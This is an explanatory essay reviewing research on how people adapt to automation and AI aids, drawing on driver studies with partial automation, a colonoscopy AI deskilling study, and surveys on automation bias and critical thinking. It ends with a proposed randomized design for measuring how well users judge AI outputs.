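Cars with partial automation steer and keep their distance on the motorway, but the driver must still watch the road. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, worked with MIT's AgeLab to record what drivers did over four weeks with such a car. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) reports two studies.

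In the first, 29 people drove a Volvo. They ate, groomed themselves or used their phones more often with the automation on than off. Two of the three groups did this more in the second half of the month than in the first, as we would expect if they were growing complacent. The third group didn't, but its members were distracted more than 30% of the time from the start. By the time this group took part, the Volvo's software had changed and the researchers were recruiting only people who drove a lot on highways, so we can't tell why it differed.

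The second study shows more directly how people learn a cue. Fourteen people who had never used partial automation drove a Tesla, which reminded them to put a hand on the wheel if it sensed no turning force. If they didn't respond, the alerts escalated, and eventually the car slowed to a stop and locked them out of the system for the rest of the trip. Over about 12,000 miles of automated driving, the drivers triggered 3,858 warnings, or about one every three miles. For about half of the warnings, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel.

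Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders per mile rose by 26%, and the rate of escalations fell by 64%. The share of reminders that escalated therefore fell by about 71%. That figure alone is a misleading measure of attention, because the drivers spent more of the time around each alert looking away from the road, with both hands off the wheel or doing something else. They had learned how long they could ignore a reminder and how small a nudge would stop it.

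The drivers responded about half a second faster, and their response had become a way to silence the alert. This looks more like habit than habituation. They had learned what the system required of them, which may have little to do with whether it was about to make a mistake.

The samples are small, and drivers differed widely, with one person accounting for 12 of the 16 lockouts. IIHS says the effect on safety is hard to measure because drivers lapsed more often but responded sooner. Neither study tested whether people learned to predict when the automation would fail. An experienced driver might look at a phone on a straight, empty road and put it down before roadworks, but the overall rate of distraction would not show that skill.

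### Skill without the AI and skill at judging it

The best-known field evidence of lost skill is a 2025 colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* and detailed in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* Four Polish endoscopy centres introduced an AI that marks suspected bowel growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed without the AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after.

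The 6-percentage-point difference is statistically significant and persisted after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But they did not randomly assign doctors to use the AI, and they had no comparison group that continued without it. *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the patients, the season or some wider trend could have changed between the two periods. Three months is also too short to show whether the loss would grow, level off or disappear once the doctors went back to working alone.

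If the AI did cause the decline, it made the doctors worse at finding adenomas without help, but not necessarily worse at judging the AI. With the AI on, a doctor has to decide whether a marked spot is really a growth and whether an unmarked area needs a closer look, and the study did not measure how well doctors made either decision.

The two abilities overlap, because finding what the AI has missed takes the same skill as finding growths alone. Suppose the AI marks 85 of every 100 growths, and a doctor finds 60% of growths without help, including 60% of those the AI misses. If the doctor accepts all the correct marks, together they find 85 + 9 = 94. If the doctor's unaided rate then falls by a fifth, to 48%, together they still find about 92. A hospital that looked only at results with the AI would hardly notice the loss until the AI broke down or an update made it miss more.

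The same doctor could have become better at judging the AI's marks while getting worse at finding growths unaided. After a few hundred procedures, they might know that the AI tends to mistake bubbles for growths, and correctly dismiss those marks. Conversely, a tax adviser who still knows the law well may have stopped checking the chatbot's answers against it, and so miss errors they could easily find.

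Loss of unaided skill is probably more serious when the user is the only check on the AI, as when a doctor looks for growths the AI missed. It matters less when cues or other people's reports show which outputs are doubtful. An office worker who can no longer write a formula from memory can still learn that an assistant's formulas fail on blank cells. To find out how years of use affect both unaided skill and the ability to judge the AI, researchers would have to test people alone and with the AI, and include cases where the researchers know the AI is wrong.

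### Comparing novices with veterans

A survey is far cheaper than following people for years. Researchers can ask thousands of people on the same day how much they know about AI, then see whether those who know more use it better. Horowitz and Kahn (2024) combined a survey with an experiment in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with the help of advice, and compared how people with different backgrounds in AI responded to the advice.

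People with the least background in AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those with a little more tended to follow it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among people with the most background. Horowitz and Kahn compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know. A study that divided people only into novices and experts could miss the middle group, who were the most likely to follow the AI's advice too readily.

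Horowitz and Kahn observed each person only once, so the curve does not show that individual users move from suspicion through credulity to sound judgment. People with a strong background in AI may have been careful thinkers before they studied it. The participants' background was also in AI generally, and none had months of practice with the aid that advised them.

*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) collected 936 examples of generative AI use at work from 319 people. People who were more confident in the AI's ability to do a task said they thought less critically about it, while those who were more confident in their own ability said they thought more critically. Trust in the AI may have led people to stop checking its work. But people may also have been confident in the AI on tasks that it does well and that need little thought, in which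 case putting in less effort was sensible. The survey can't show which explanation is right, because it measured what people remembered of their thinking and not whether they caught errors.

Knowing more about AI may go with overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2026), people who solved logic problems with ChatGPT's help scored better than people usually do without it, but overestimated how well they had done. Participants with higher scores for AI literacy were more confident, yet less accurate about their own performance. De Jong notes that most participants relied on single prompts without follow-up questions, which gave them little chance to discover a mistake. However, a person could misjudge their own score and still be good at spotting which of ChatGPT's answers were wrong. The literacy result also doesn't show that learning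 about AI made anyone overconfident, because confident people may be more drawn to the subject or may rate their own knowledge more generously.

A survey on a single date also can't separate how long people have used AI from when they started, however large the sample. People with three years' experience learned on older models, which made clumsier mistakes, and they may have chosen AI when few of their colleagues did. If they are more careful than newcomers, the cause could be practice, the models they began with or the kind of person who starts early. The experienced group also leaves out people who tried AI three years ago and gave it up, while the newcomers still include some who will do the same.

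An employer introducing an assistant could separate these causes by randomly choosing half its staff to get it in January and giving it to the other half in July. In August, everyone, including people who had stopped using the assistant, would judge the same set of outputs from the same version, some containing planted errors. Because the halves were chosen at random, a clear difference in d′ between them would be the effect of getting access six months earlier.
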